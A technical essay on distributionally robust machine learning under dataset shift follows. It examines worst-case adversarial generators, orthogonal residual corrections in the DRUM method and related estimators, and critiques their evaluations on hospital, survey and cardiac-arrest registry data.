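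An analyst can check a trained adversary against a much simpler one. Adding a constant to each of the source generator's three outputs gives a family of shifts with only three parameters, so the analyst can try a grid of values, discard those over budget and compute the mean-square prediction for the rest. If any of these shifts gives a lower value than the trained network, the network has not found the worst case. The analyst could also adopt P-DRO's practice of saving adversaries, by keeping the generators from several training runs and using the most harmful one within the budget.

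A stronger search can make the worst case look worse than it is, because the adversary minimises the outcome model's predictions rather than the real recovery rates. Suppose ten different shifts would all lower recovery to 10%, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 6.9%, and with a hundred such shifts the lowest will average about 5.0%. A more flexible generator can produce more shifts, so its search covers more of these errors. They are likely to be largest at unusual values of A, where the source has few patients.

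Thams and colleagues observed this in the face experiment when they searched for the worst shift by reweighting the data instead of using the quadratic approximation. The search estimated an accuracy of 82.1% under the shift it selected, but the real accuracy was 88.9%. It had greatly overstated the harm of that shift, which was less harmful than the one the quadratic method found. DRUM can have the same problem. It also uses the same outcome model to train the generator and to make the final predictions, so an error in that model that misdirects the generator also distorts the predictions the hospital gives its patients.

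## Correcting for errors in the estimated components

In its basic form, DRUM is a plug-in estimator that substitutes an estimated outcome model f̂ for the true f̄ in the formula for the robust predictor. Any error in f̂ therefore carries over into the predictions. Li and colleagues point out that this is wasteful because the predictor depends only on the shared covariates, which makes it simpler to learn than the outcome model, which relates recovery to those covariates together with response time, drug dose and pH.

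The adversary increases the effect of these errors on the prediction. In the hypothetical patient example, 30% of patients recover if their blood pH is near normal and 5% if their blood is severely acidic. Suppose f̂ is right about the first group but gives the acidic patients a 9% chance, as a regularised model might when it pulls estimates for extreme groups towards the average. In the source, 40% of patients are acidic, so the error adds 1.6 percentage points to the average prediction. If the worst-case generator makes 90% of them acidic, the same error adds 3.6 points, and the prediction is 11.1% instead of 7.5%.

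### Adding back the residuals

The analyst can detect this error in the source data, which include real outcomes for acidic patients. Among those patients the residual, Y − f̂, averages −4 points. To measure the error's effect under the generator's mix of patients, the analyst weights each residual by the density ratio ω(x, a), which is how common a combination of X and A is under the generator divided by how common it is in the source. Here ω is 0.1/0.6 = 0.17 for near-normal patients and 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 for acidic ones. The weighted average residual is 0.4 × 2.25 × (−0.04) = −0.036, and adding it to 11.1% gives 7.5%.

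The weights are estimates too. Suppose they come out as 0.33 and 2.0:

| Method | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model alone | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Weighted outcomes, no outcome model | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Outcome model plus weighted residuals | 7.5% | 7.9% |

With both components wrong, the combined estimate is off by 0.4 points, while either component alone is off by at least 2.5. The remaining error is a product:

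$$E_P\big[(\hat\omega-\omega)(\bar f-\hat f)\big].$$

It vanishes if either component is right and is small if both are roughly right.

Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. Let M(f) be the expected value of the estimate when the analyst uses f as the outcome model. The estimate is orthogonal with respect to f̄ if

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,M(\bar f+t\,h)\Big|_{t=0}=0$$

for every direction of error h. A loss function can have a similar property. *Overlap-Adaptive Regularization for Conditional Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) defines it as a zero cross-derivative, which means that a small error in a nuisance function leaves the slope of the loss at the best predictor unchanged.

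Orthogonality matters because the error of flexible methods shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. The error of an ordinary average shrinks like n^{−1/2}, called the root-n rate, but a neural network's error might shrink only like n^{−1/4}. With 10,000 patients, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1. The product of two errors of 0.1 is 0.01, so two slow estimates can yield a root-n result.

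The residuals must come from patients the outcome model was not trained on. A flexible network can fit its training outcomes exactly, in which case the residuals for those patients are all zero and the correction adds nothing, even if the network predicts poorly for other patients. Cross-fitting avoids this by training the model on one part of the data, computing residuals on another, and rotating the parts so that every patient contributes.

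Residuals from patients whose data were not used to choose the shift also help correct for the adversary's tendency to select estimation errors. If the weights are right, these residuals bring the lowest of the ten estimates in the earlier example from 6.9% back to the true 10% on average.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses the same construction without an adversary to estimate a model's average loss in a target population. It adds weighted residuals from labelled source patients to predicted losses for target patients. These corrections don't help an analyst choose δ. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) uses machine learning for quantities that the data identify and worst-case reasoning for those that they don't.

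### The worst-case risk of a finished model

A worst-case risk is harder to estimate than an average under a known shift, because the analyst must also estimate which shift is worst. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2021) solves this problem for a model that has already been trained. The analyst chooses variables Z, whose distribution stays fixed, and variables W, whose distribution given Z may change. To study a change in hospital testing policy, for example, Z is the patient's demographics and disease status, and W is whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test.

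The analyst also chooses a share s. The adversary then selects the share s of patients with the highest expected loss, taking the same fraction at every value of Z so that the patient population does not change. This amounts to capping the likelihood ratio of W given Z at 1/s, with no lower limit.

Let μ(w, z) be the expected loss given W and Z, and let η(z) be the cut-off above which the share s of these expected losses lies. The estimator averages the following quantity over patients, using cross-fitted estimates of μ and η:

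$$\frac1s\Big[(\hat\mu-\hat\eta)_+ + \mathbf 1\{\hat\mu\ge\hat\eta\}\,(\ell-\hat\mu)\Big]+\hat\eta .$$

The first term in the bracket is the plug-in part and the second is the residual correction. For a selected patient they sum to ℓ − η̂, so μ̂ cancels. If the selected group has the right size at every z, the estimate is therefore the average actual loss of the selected patients, and the loss model is used only to select them.

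Mistakes in that decision do little harm because they mostly affect patients whose expected loss is close to the cut-off. There are few such patients, and swapping one for another barely changes the average. An error in μ̂ therefore has only a second-order effect. So does an error in η̂, because the true cut-off minimises the worst-case formula, which is flat at its minimum.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimate is normally distributed around the true worst-case risk at the root-N rate, which gives ordinary confidence intervals. The proof requires both the largest error of μ̂ at any (w, z) and the error of η̂ as a quantile of μ̂ to shrink faster than N^{−1/3}. With 10,000 patients, N^{−1/3} is about 0.05. If the errors shrink more slowly, the estimate may still converge, but the intervals may be wrong.

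The theorem also requires the expected losses to have a positive density at the cut-off. When W takes only a few values, as with a test that a doctor either orders or doesn't, many patients can have the same expected loss. The researchers break these ties by adding a little random noise to μ̂, which introduces a small bias that the analyst controls. Small shares are also difficult because the variance grows like 1/s², and a regularised model may smooth over a rare group with very high losses, so the estimate can understate the worst case.

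The researchers tested the method on a sepsis model from a hospital with 278,947 emergency visits, using 10,000 held-out patients. Doctors there ordered the test for 11% of patients. A second hospital had similar patients but ordered it for 23%. The ordering rate was also 23% among the 39% of the first hospital's patients for whom the model performed worst, so the researchers compared the estimated accuracy for that group with the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. The two were roughly equal, and the actual accuracy was well within the estimate's 95% interval.

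That is encouraging, but it is a single comparison. A worst case is a bound, and the second hospital's testing policy didn't have to be the worst one with a 23% ordering rate, so the close match may be partly luck. In the selected groups, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test weakens as s falls, which suggests that the model would do worst at a hospital that tests widely instead of selectively.

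### The worst-case value of a policy

Wang and colleagues correct a different worst-case quantity, the value of a policy under a KL budget at every x. Their dual formula turns the problem into fitting two multipliers, α(x) and η(x), that minimise an average. Let K̂(x, y) be the expression inside that average with the fitted multipliers, and k̂(x) a regression of K̂ on the covariates. Each person in the data received some action T from past decision-makers, who chose it with estimated probability π̂₀(T | X). For a new policy π the estimate is

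$$-\frac1n\sum_i\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{T_i=\pi(X_i)\}}{\hat\pi_0(T_i\mid X_i)}\big(\hat K(X_i,Y_i)-\hat k(X_i)\big)+\hat k(X_i)\right].$$

This is again a plug-in prediction plus a weighted residual. The residual is weighted because the data contain rewards only for the actions people received. The procedure uses at least three folds. One is used to estimate the multipliers and the action probabilities, another to fit k̂, and a third to compute the average. The folds then swap roles.

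The errors in π̂₀ and k̂ affect the corrected estimate through their product. Wang and colleagues therefore require these errors to shrink faster than n^{−γ₁} and n^{−γ₂}, with γ₁ + γ₂ at least 1/2. The error in the multipliers has a squared effect because the correct multipliers minimise the dual, so it must shrink faster than n^{−1/4} on its own.

For the patients with a 20% chance of recovery, for example, the best α at δ = 0.061 is about 0.89, and the worst-case recovery rate is 7.48%. If the analyst uses α = 1.0, with the best η for that α, the formula gives 7.42%. With α = 1.11, it gives 7.26%, so doubling the error in α nearly quadruples the error in the result. The error is also on the cautious side, since wrong multipliers can only make the policy look worse.

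The n^{−1/4} condition limits how complicated the multipliers can be. For the spline method that Wang and colleagues use, it holds when the multipliers' smoothness (roughly, the number of derivatives they have) exceeds half the number of covariates. With five covariates, that means a smoothness above 2.5. With 40, it means above 20, which is hard to believe of any medical relationship.

Under these conditions, the estimated policy value converges at the root-n rate and is asymptotically normal. The researchers then search for the policy with the highest estimated value. Fitting new multipliers for every candidate policy would be infeasible, so they fit one pair of functions for each action and combine them. The policy they find falls short of the best one by an amount that shrinks at the rate n^{−1/2}, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate.

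### DRUM's correction step by step

DRUM needs a separate corrected prediction for each patient. Its procedure starts from the plug-in version and its trained generator ĝ, and splits the source and target data into three folds each.

1. Train an outcome model on each source fold and compute its residuals on the next fold.
2. Use ĝ to generate values of A for target patients. Train a classifier to tell these (X, A) pairs from real source pairs. If p̂ is the estimated probability that a pair is real, the density ratio is ω̂ = (1 − p̂)/p̂, rescaled to average 1 within each fold.
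3. Retrain the generator in each fold, with an extra term meant to correct its objective.
4. Predict outcomes for the target patients in each fold, using an outcome model and a retrained generator from the other two.
5. Give every patient a pseudo-outcome F, and train a final network to predict F from X on the pooled source and target patients.

With n source patients and N target patients, the pseudo-outcome is

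$$F_i=\begin{cases}\hat\omega(X_i,A_i)\,\big[Y_i-\hat f(X_i,A_i)\big] & \text{for a source patient,}\\[4pt] \dfrac nN\,E_\epsilon\big[\hat f(X_i,\hat g(X_i,\epsilon))\big] & \text{for a target patient.}\end{cases}$$

A single pseudo-outcome carries little information about a patient and is meaningful only when averaged with many others. In the pH example, F is 2.25 × 0.91 = 2.05 for an acidic source patient who recovers and 2.25 × (−0.09) = −0.20 for one who doesn't. Large weights make the averages noisy. In the cardiac-arrest study, Li and colleagues cap the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves some of the error uncorrected where the generator differs most from the source.

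### Proving orthogonality in the outcome model

Li and colleagues prove orthogonality for the average of F over all patients. For a fixed generator g with correct density ratio ω, weighting source patients by ω reproduces the generator's population Q^g, so E_P[ωh] = E_{Q^g}[h] for any function h.

Now replace f̄ by f̄ + th. Source patients make up a share n/(n+N) of the pooled data, and their residuals fall by th, so their contribution to the average changes by

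$$-\,t\,\frac{n}{n+N}\,E_P[\omega h]=-\,t\,\frac{n}{n+N}\,E_{Q^g}[h].$$

Target patients make up a share N/(n+N), and the factor n/N multiplies their predictions, so their contribution changes by

$$+\,t\,\frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac nN\,E_{Q^g}[h]=+\,t\,\frac{n}{n+N}\,E_{Q^g}[h].$$

The two changes cancel. Both are exactly proportional to t, so with the correct ω they cancel for errors of any size.

The proof holds the density ratio and the generator fixed at their population values. An error in ω̂ is fairly harmless because it is multiplied by the error in f̂. The generator is a more serious problem because DRUM trains it on f̂, so an error in f̂ changes which distribution of A counts as the worst.

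Subbaswamy et al. and Wang et al. face the same dependence, but they estimate the value of an optimum, which hardly changes when the adversary's choice is slightly off. DRUM's predictor, by contrast, is the mean outcome under the adversary's chosen distribution, so it changes whenever that distribution does.

The earlier example with shockable and non-shockable patients, the US mix of the two and an average budget of 0.02 shows the size of the effect. Suppose f̂ gives non-shockable patients with A = 1 a 35% chance of recovery instead of the true 25%, and is otherwise right. The adversary then spends more of its budget on non-shockable patients, because shifting A seems to matter more for them:

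| Outcome model and generator | Shockable | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 16.3% | 10.1% |
| Wrong outcome model, no correction | 16.8% | 11.9% |
| Outcome model fully corrected, generator unchanged | 16.8% | 9.6% |

The correction removes most of the error for non-shockable patients, taking the prediction from 1.8 points too high to 0.5 points too low. If f̂ had given 30% instead of 35%, halving its error, about 0.26 points of error would remain after the correction. The remaining error is first-order because it halves when the error in f̂ halves, whereas a second-order error would fall to a quarter.

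### The generator's corrected objective

Retraining the generator is supposed to deal with this leftover. To the generator's usual objective, Li and colleagues add the term

$$\frac2n\sum_{i}\hat\omega(X_i,A_i)\,\hat m(X_i)\,\big[Y_i-\hat f(X_i,A_i)\big],$$

where m̂(X_i) is the average prediction under the preliminary generator ĝ. As printed, the term does not contain φ, the parameters being trained. The density ratio, the prediction and the residual all come from earlier steps. The term is therefore a constant with a gradient of zero, and training proceeds exactly as it would without it.

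A working version follows from the same algebra as the proof. Write m_φ for the mean prediction under a generator with parameters φ, and ω_φ for its density ratio. Changing f̄ by th changes the adversary's objective, E_Q[m_φ²], by about

$$2t\,E_{Q}\big[m_\phi(X)\,h(X,g_\phi(X,\epsilon))\big]=2t\,E_P\big[\omega_\phi\,m_\phi\,h\big].$$

The correction should therefore use ω_φ and m_φ in place of ω̂ and m̂, so that it changes with the generator. m_φ is easy to compute, but the density ratio ω_φ is harder, because a classifier gives the ratio only for the generator whose draws it was trained on. The analyst would have to retrain the classifier every few steps, which brings back the second network that the energy score had made unnecessary.

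The printed algorithm also differs from the proof, because it estimates ω̂ from the preliminary generator but makes the target predictions with the retrained one, while the proof uses a single generator for both. Suppose that in the pH example the preliminary generator makes 90% of patients acidic and the retrained one 80%. The residual correction then subtracts 3.6 points from a prediction that is only 3.2 points too high. This probably matters little in the cardiac-arrest study, since the generator seems to have barely changed in training.

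### What the final regression estimates

The theorem concerns the average of F over everyone, but a hospital needs predictions for particular patients. *Orthogonal Inference for Conditional Z-Estimation without Cross-Fitting* (2026) covers quantities that vary with a covariate, so it requires orthogonality at almost every covariate value. In one application, it bounds the error at a given value by a product of the nuisance errors among people with that value. These errors can be large for a rare kind of patient even when they are small on average.

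For DRUM the cancellation does hold at each x. The trouble lies in what remains after it. Let p and q be the densities of X in the source and the target. Among pooled patients with covariates x, source and target patients occur in the ratio np(x) to Nq(x). At this x, the weighted residuals of the source patients average (q(x)/p(x)) times the mean of f̄ − f̂ under the generator. Combining the two groups gives

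$$E[F\mid X=x]=\frac{n\,q(x)\,E_g[\bar f-\hat f\mid x]+n\,q(x)\,E_g[\hat f\mid x]}{n\,p(x)+N\,q(x)}=m(x)\,\frac{n\,q(x)}{n\,p(x)+N\,q(x)} .$$

The error in f̂ is gone, but the result is the robust prediction m(x) multiplied by a factor that depends on x. A network trained to predict F from X learns this product instead of m(x). Even if the source and the target have identical covariates, the factor is n/(n+N), which is 0.62 for the US and Singapore registries. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that errors in f̂ don't change the average of F, not that this average is correct.

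With heart rhythm as the only covariate, the registries' own counts give the factor:

| Quantity | Shockable | Non-shockable |
|---|---|---|
| US patients, np(x) | 4,236 | 5,519 |
| Singapore patients, Nq(x) | 1,032 | 4,901 |
| Singapore's mix scaled to the US sample, nq(x) | 1,697 | 8,058 |
| Factor | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Robust prediction in the earlier invented example | 17.8% | 9.1% |
| What the regression on F learns | 5.7% | 7.0% |

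The factor is smallest for patients who are common in the source and rare in the target. Shockable patients have much better prospects, yet in this example they get the lower prediction. With the full set of covariates, the factor would also vary with age, sex, witnesses and CPR.

Such a factor would lower the predicted chances of recovery and make the ranking of patients less accurate. The corrected version of DRUM ranked patients less well than the plug-in version at all three Asian sites, although noisy weights could have the same effect. Because recovery was much rarer in Asia, lowering the predictions by accident could also make them look better calibrated. This problem applies to the procedure as printed, and an implementation that rescales the final predictions or fits them differently might not have it.

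The remedy is to stop treating the source patients as ordinary observations in the final regression. The following loss is minimised at m(x):

$$\frac1N\sum_{j\in\text{target}}\Big[m(X_j)^2-2\,m(X_j)\,E_\epsilon\hat f\big(X_j,\hat g(X_j,\epsilon)\big)\Big]-\frac2n\sum_{i\in\text{source}}\hat\omega(X_i,A_i)\big[Y_i-\hat f(X_i,A_i)\big]\,m(X_i).$$

If the density ratio is correct, the second sum replaces f̂ with f̄ in the first. The result is the target average of m(X)² minus twice the product of m(X) and the robust prediction, which is minimized when m(x) equals the robust prediction at each x.

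The corrected loss differs from the printed regression only in its quadratic term. Expanding the squared errors of the pooled regression and dividing by n gives the same linear terms in m(X), but it sums m(X)² over all 15,688 patients and divides by 9,755. The corrected loss sums m(X)² over only the 5,933 Singapore patients and divides by 5,933. The correction changes a line or two of code.

The loss has close relatives. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) introduced the repair for covariate shift that Lee and Ma later analysed. For each source observation it uses

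$$\hat\rho(X)\Big[(Y-m(X))^2-(\hat f_0(X)-m(X))^2\Big]=\hat\rho(X)\Big[Y^2-\hat f_0(X)^2-2\,m(X)\,\big(Y-\hat f_0(X)\big)\Big],$$

where f̂₀ is the preliminary regression. The squares of m(X) cancel, so the source again contributes only a linear term and the quadratic term averages over target patients alone. For outcomes between −1 and 1, Lee and Ma bound the resulting error by four times the product of the errors in ρ̂ and f̂₀, plus terms that shrink as the two samples grow.

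*Black-Box Knowledge Transfer across Distinct Feature Sets* (2026) uses a loss of the same form as DRUM's corrected loss for two samples with the same covariate distribution. The quadratic term averages over one sample and the linear correction over the other, and the minimiser does not depend on the preliminary estimate. The minimiser of DRUM's corrected loss likewise does not depend on f̂, as long as the density ratio is correct and the generator stays fixed.

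## Does worst-case training help on real shifts?

Sahoo and colleagues first tested RU regression on simulated data, where they could compare it with a model trained on the target itself. Everyone in the simulation belongs to one of two groups, which the model can't see, and outcomes are much higher in the second group. That group makes up 20% of the source. The researchers varied its share of the target and recorded the mean squared error:

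| Second group's share of target | Smallest Γ that allows it | Ordinary training | RU regression, Γ = 2 | RU regression, Γ = 16 | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 6.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| 20% (no shift) | 1 | 10.5 | 11.8 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 20.9 | 17.0 | 15.9 | 15.7 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 27.9 | 20.5 | 17.0 | 13.3 |
| 90% | 8 | 34.9 | 24.0 | 18.1 | 6.3 |

The second column follows from the shares. Going from 20% to 50%, for example, multiplies the second group's probability by 2.5.

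With Γ = 2, three of the four shifted targets lie outside the uncertainty set, and RU regression beats ordinary training on all three. On the one shifted target inside the set, its error is 45% higher than ordinary training's. This is consistent with the guarantee, which concerns the worst target in the set. Among targets in the set that differ only in group shares, the worst has 40% in the second group. The errors there would be about 15.3 for RU regression and 17.4 for ordinary training. For these targets, which method did better depended more on the direction of the shift than on whether the set contained the target.

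A simulation with 16 covariates gave the same pattern. With Γ = 16, RU regression doubled the error when the second group shrank to 10% of the target (0.057 against 0.028) and halved it when the group grew to 90% (0.074 against 0.148).

### Hospital stays with an artificial shift

The same researchers then used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model predicts how many days a patient will spend in intensive care, from 17 measurements taken in the first 24 hours. To create a shift, they weighted each test patient in proportion to the length of stay, so a ten-day stay counted ten times as much as a one-day stay. The September 2022 draft gives these mean squared errors:

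| Method | Error without shift | Error with shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.23 | 6.93 |
| RU regression, Γ = 1.5 | 3.23 | 6.66 |
| RU regression, Γ = 2 | 3.27 | 6.61 |
| RU regression, Γ = 2.5 | 3.35 | 6.31 |
| RU regression, Γ = 3 | 3.44 | 6.06 |

At Γ = 3, the robust model's error is 12.5% lower under the shift and 6.5% higher without it. A hospital that expected either no shift or exactly this one would do better with the robust model if it put the chance of the shift above about 20%.

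That is a good trade, but the test favoured the method. Stays can't be shorter than zero days but run up to ten in this dataset, so the largest errors tend to come from patients who stay much longer than the model predicts. RU regression gives those patients extra weight during training, and the test gave them extra weight too. Sahoo and colleagues stress that the method had no information about how the test set would differ, but squared error and a skewed outcome were enough to make it give long stays more weight. Weighting the test towards short stays would have made it harder, and the robust model might well have lost.

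The June 2026 draft reverses the experiment by training on biased samples and testing on the original patients. The researchers drew two biased samples, using weights based on the distribution of stays, and tried Γ = 2, 4, 8 and 16. As Γ rose, the error on the biased population increased and the error on the original population fell. They also trained the version of RU regression with a joint budget. Its error on the biased population hardly changed and its error on the original population fell only modestly, so its trade-off was much the same as that of ordinary training. They suggest that the joint adversary uses its budget on patients whose stays no model can predict, which matches what they found in their simulations.

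Both versions of the study use real patients, but the researchers constructed the shift. They made it depend on the outcome through a known weight, which is close to what RU regression assumes. A model moved to another hospital would also face differences in how staff take measurements and decide when to discharge patients.

### An online survey and a better one

The second study uses a naturally occurring shift between two surveys. The source is the 2021 Household Pulse Survey, an online survey by the US Census Bureau with 1,121,213 responses and a response rate of 2–10%. The target is a telephone survey by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with 423,807 responses and a response rate of 44%. The model predicts a mental-health score from 44 covariates, including age, income, insurance and characteristics of the person's state. Ronald Kessler and colleagues had already found that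 a model trained on the online survey overestimates mental illness relative to one trained on the telephone survey.

Sahoo and colleagues compared RU regression with ordinary training, using both linear models and neural networks. They also compared it with XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. The linear models need the density ratio, which the researchers estimated from age, gender, education, income and race. They plotted the errors but did not tabulate them, so the study gives no precise estimate of the benefit.

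The design also has a weakness that better reporting wouldn't fix, because the two surveys measure anxiety and depression differently. The online survey uses a four-question scale, while the telephone survey asks about the past 30 days. The researchers converted the telephone answers into comparable scores using 2018 responses from Guam, Oregon, Tennessee and Ohio. Any error in the conversion looks like a conditional shift. A robust model could therefore appear to handle non-response well when it had only adjusted to a different questionnaire, or appear to handle non-response badly because the questionnaire changed.

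### DRUM on simulated shifts

Li and colleagues tested DRUM in three simulated settings, each with 5,000 source observations, 1,000 target observations and 15 shared covariates. In the first, five missing covariates depend linearly on the shared ones. The second has two missing covariates and a nonlinear relation. The third keeps the nonlinear relation and varies the number of missing covariates from three to ten.

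The ten baselines were:

- ordinary training and a robust method with a joint budget, both trained on source data alone
- two methods that reweight the source to match the target's covariates
- six methods that fill in the target's outcomes (with an average, or with one of two regression-based procedures) and then train on the pooled data, with or without a joint budget

For each setting, the researchers generated 500 test sets by randomly changing how A depended on X, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. They divided each squared error by the variance of the source's outcome. DRUM had the lowest average error throughout, and the corrected version always beat the uncorrected one. In the first setting, the worst error across the 500 test sets was above 3.8 for ordinary training, the joint budget and both weighting methods. In the third setting, it exceeded 5.0 for several numbers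 of missing covariates. The best baseline, which combined average-filled outcomes with a joint budget, came close to DRUM's worst-case error in parts of the third setting.

The test sets change A in a way that favours any method that makes small predictions, so these very strong results are weaker evidence than they look. In the source, the coefficients linking A to X are all zero or positive. For each test set, the researchers multiply every coefficient by a random number between −s and s, where s is the scale of the change. The multipliers average zero, so across the 500 test sets the missing covariates A have no consistent relation to the shared covariates X. Most of what a model learned from the source about predicting Y from X is then misleading.

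The published formulas for the first setting give an average outcome of 2.05 in the source. In the test sets, the average is 0.46 at the smallest scale, 0.71 at s = 1 and 1.32 at the largest. DRUM's adversary pulls predictions towards zero, and the test outcomes are also closer to zero on average than the source outcomes. At s = 1, predicting zero for everyone would have an average error of roughly 0.4 on the researchers' scale. None of the ten baselines predicts zero for everyone, although that is the null predictor in DRUM's own objective.

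The ranking of the baselines supports this reading. The strongest competitor in all three settings fills every missing target outcome with the same average, which is a crude model of the target but flattens the predictions. The simulations show that DRUM works well when the source's signal mostly disappears. A fuller test would include targets where A depends on X in the same direction as in the source but more strongly, so that shrinking the predictions would do harm.

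### Cardiac arrest in Singapore, Japan and Korea

The cardiac-arrest study is DRUM's only test on a natural shift. After training on the US registry and on Singapore's covariates, Li and colleagues scored the corrected version and the ten baselines in all three Asian registries. DRUM had the lowest Brier score at every site. Here are its scores beside those of some much simpler predictions:

| Site | Best of ten baselines | Corrected DRUM | Site's outcome rate for everyone | Zero for everyone | Best local model |
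|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.0437 | 0.0320 | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.0283 |
| Japan | 0.0319 | 0.0315 | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.0295 |
| Korea | 0.0363 | 0.0359 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.0335 |

If a share p of patients recover, the constant prediction p has a Brier score of p(1 − p), and the constant prediction zero has a score of p. For Singapore, p is 3.3%, the accuracy in the study's results of a rule that classified every test patient as recovering. The share in the whole cohort is slightly lower, at 3.1%. The researchers trained the local models on 80% of each site's outcomes and tested them on the remaining 20%.

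In Singapore, where DRUM's advantage over the baselines is largest, it does no better than giving every patient the same probability. All ten baselines do worse there than predicting that nobody will recover. The large gap in Singapore is therefore due more to the baselines overestimating recovery than to DRUM distinguishing well between patients. DRUM does improve on a constant prediction by 5% in Japan and 10% in Korea, but the best baseline improves on it by nearly as much (4% and 9%), and local models by more (11% and 16%).

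The constant prediction isn't a fair comparison, because a hospital without outcome data wouldn't know its own recovery rate. But it still shows how much of the score a model can achieve by getting only the average right.

Calibration has the same limitation. Li and colleagues sort patients into eight or ten groups by predicted probability, then average the gap between each group's mean prediction and its observed rate. DRUM reduced this calibration error by at least 45% at every site compared with ordinary training, the best baseline. But predicting the site's outcome rate for every patient would give an error of zero. When a model's predictions are too high in every group, its calibration error equals its average prediction minus the outcome rate. Because good outcomes were so much rarer in Asia, almost anything that lowered the predictions would have improved calibration.

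The robust baseline with a joint budget moved predictions in the wrong direction. Among Singapore patients with poor outcomes, ordinary training gave 44% a recovery chance below 5%, while the joint-budget method did so for only 33%. The share also fell in Japan (from 68% to 58%) and Korea (from 48% to 36%). An adversary that maximises ordinary prediction error usually pushes probabilities towards 50%, which made these predictions worse. The method whose reference was zero also guards against a worst case, but it moved predictions in the opposite direction, which happened to suit the Asian patients.

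The Singapore figures are also uncertain. The 95% interval for ordinary training's AUC runs from 0.765 to 0.904. The intervals for the local models are about as wide, and the researchers tested those models on about 1,190 patients, of whom roughly 37 recovered, so DRUM's test set in Singapore was probably of a similar size.

### What the correction changed

The study includes two versions of DRUM, and they behave very differently:

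| Measure | Version | Singapore | Japan | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | Ordinary training | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.909 |
| AUC | DRUM, uncorrected | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.911 |
| AUC | DRUM, corrected | 0.777 | 0.769 | 0.853 |
| Poor outcomes given a chance below 5% | Ordinary training | 44% | 68% | 48% |
| Poor outcomes given a chance below 5% | DRUM, uncorrected | 33% | 57% | 35% |
| Poor outcomes given a chance below 5% | DRUM, corrected | 43% | 67% | 51% |

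The uncorrected version ranks patients as well as ordinary training does. The correction reduces the AUC by 0.05 to 0.06 at each site, and in Japan and Korea the confidence intervals of the two versions are far apart. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive to how well a model finds the few patients who recover, falls by about a quarter in Japan and Korea and by about a third in Singapore.

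Li and colleagues defend this as a trade-off. Clinicians often act on the predicted probability itself, for example by offering treatment above a cut-off, so they may prefer accurate probabilities to an accurate ranking. The researchers also found that the corrected version was competitive at cut-offs of 3% and 5% in precision, specificity and F1, which combines precision with the share of recovering patients identified.

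The share of recovering patients that each model identifies isn't reported separately, but it can be estimated from the other reported figures. With a 5% cut-off in Singapore, ordinary training would identify about 92% of the patients who recover and corrected DRUM about 84%, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The shares are about 97% and 92% in Korea, and 75% and 72% in Japan. If the cut-off decided who received aggressive treatment, the corrected model would miss about twice as many recovering patients in Singapore as the ordinarily trained model.

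Better calibration also doesn't require a worse ranking. Shifting the log-odds of every prediction by the same amount can lower the average prediction to any desired level without changing the order of the patients or the AUC. Li and colleagues could have used the small labelled subset with which they chose DRUM's settings to estimate a rough outcome rate and adjust the ordinary model in this way, keeping its AUC at 0.838. This adjusted model would be harder for DRUM to beat than any of the ten baselines.

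### Which stage produced the improvement

DRUM's corrected predictions come from an outcome model that uses A, an adversary that shifts A, and a final regression on pseudo-outcomes. The adversary probably contributed little, since the values of A it generates stay close to the source's. The uncorrected version also includes the adversary, but at the 5% cut-off it behaves much like the two weighting methods, which have no adversary.

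That leaves the correction, which is meant to remove errors in the outcome model and may have removed some. But as printed, the final regression also multiplies each prediction by a factor that depends on X, and this alone could produce an improvement of the reported size. For example, the invented recovery rates used earlier, 35% for shockable patients and 7% for the others, average 11.9% with Singapore's mix of patients, which is 8.8 points above the cohort's actual rate. The factors of 0.32 and 0.77 lower these rates to 11.2% and 5.4%, which average 6.4%. The excess falls to 3.3 points, a reduction of about 60%.

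The factor would also explain why corrected DRUM and ordinary training have very different calibration errors even though they give predictions below 5% to similar shares of the patients who had poor outcomes. Much of the difference therefore probably comes from patients with higher predictions, which the factor cuts the most.

This is circumstantial, and the researchers' software may differ from the printed algorithm. A few further runs would settle it:

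- **Calibration of the uncorrected version.** Li and colleagues give Brier scores and calibration errors for the corrected version only. If the uncorrected version scored about as well, the adversary or the outcome model would deserve the credit.
- **The full procedure with δ = 0.** Keeping the source's distribution of A while leaving everything else in place would isolate the adversary's contribution. If the results barely changed, the improvement would have nothing to do with worst-case training.
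- **The corrected loss.** Fitting the final predictor with a loss that removes the unwanted factor would show how much of the improvement survives.
- **The opposite coding of the outcome.** If the adversary matters, coding death or severe disability as 1 should make calibration worse.

The second run needs no new data and changes only one setting, so it is the most direct test of whether robustness helped.

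### When the robust classifier is the ordinary one

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, in classification, training for the worst case among all distributions within a given f-divergence of the source can produce the same classifier that best fits the source.

When the loss simply counts mistakes, the adversary can only raise the probability of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. For a given KL budget, how far it can raise that probability depends only on the error rate. With a budget of 0.061, an error rate of 10% can rise to at most 22%, and an error rate of 20% to at most 35%. The worst-case error rises with the ordinary error, so the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error, unless the budget is so large that the adversary can make every candidate wrong all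 the time.

Classifiers usually train on a smoother loss such as cross-entropy, and there the predictions do change. Under a joint KL budget, the worst case weights each observation in proportion to exp(ℓ/α), for some number α. A flexible model that minimises cross-entropy against this adversary predicts m(x), where

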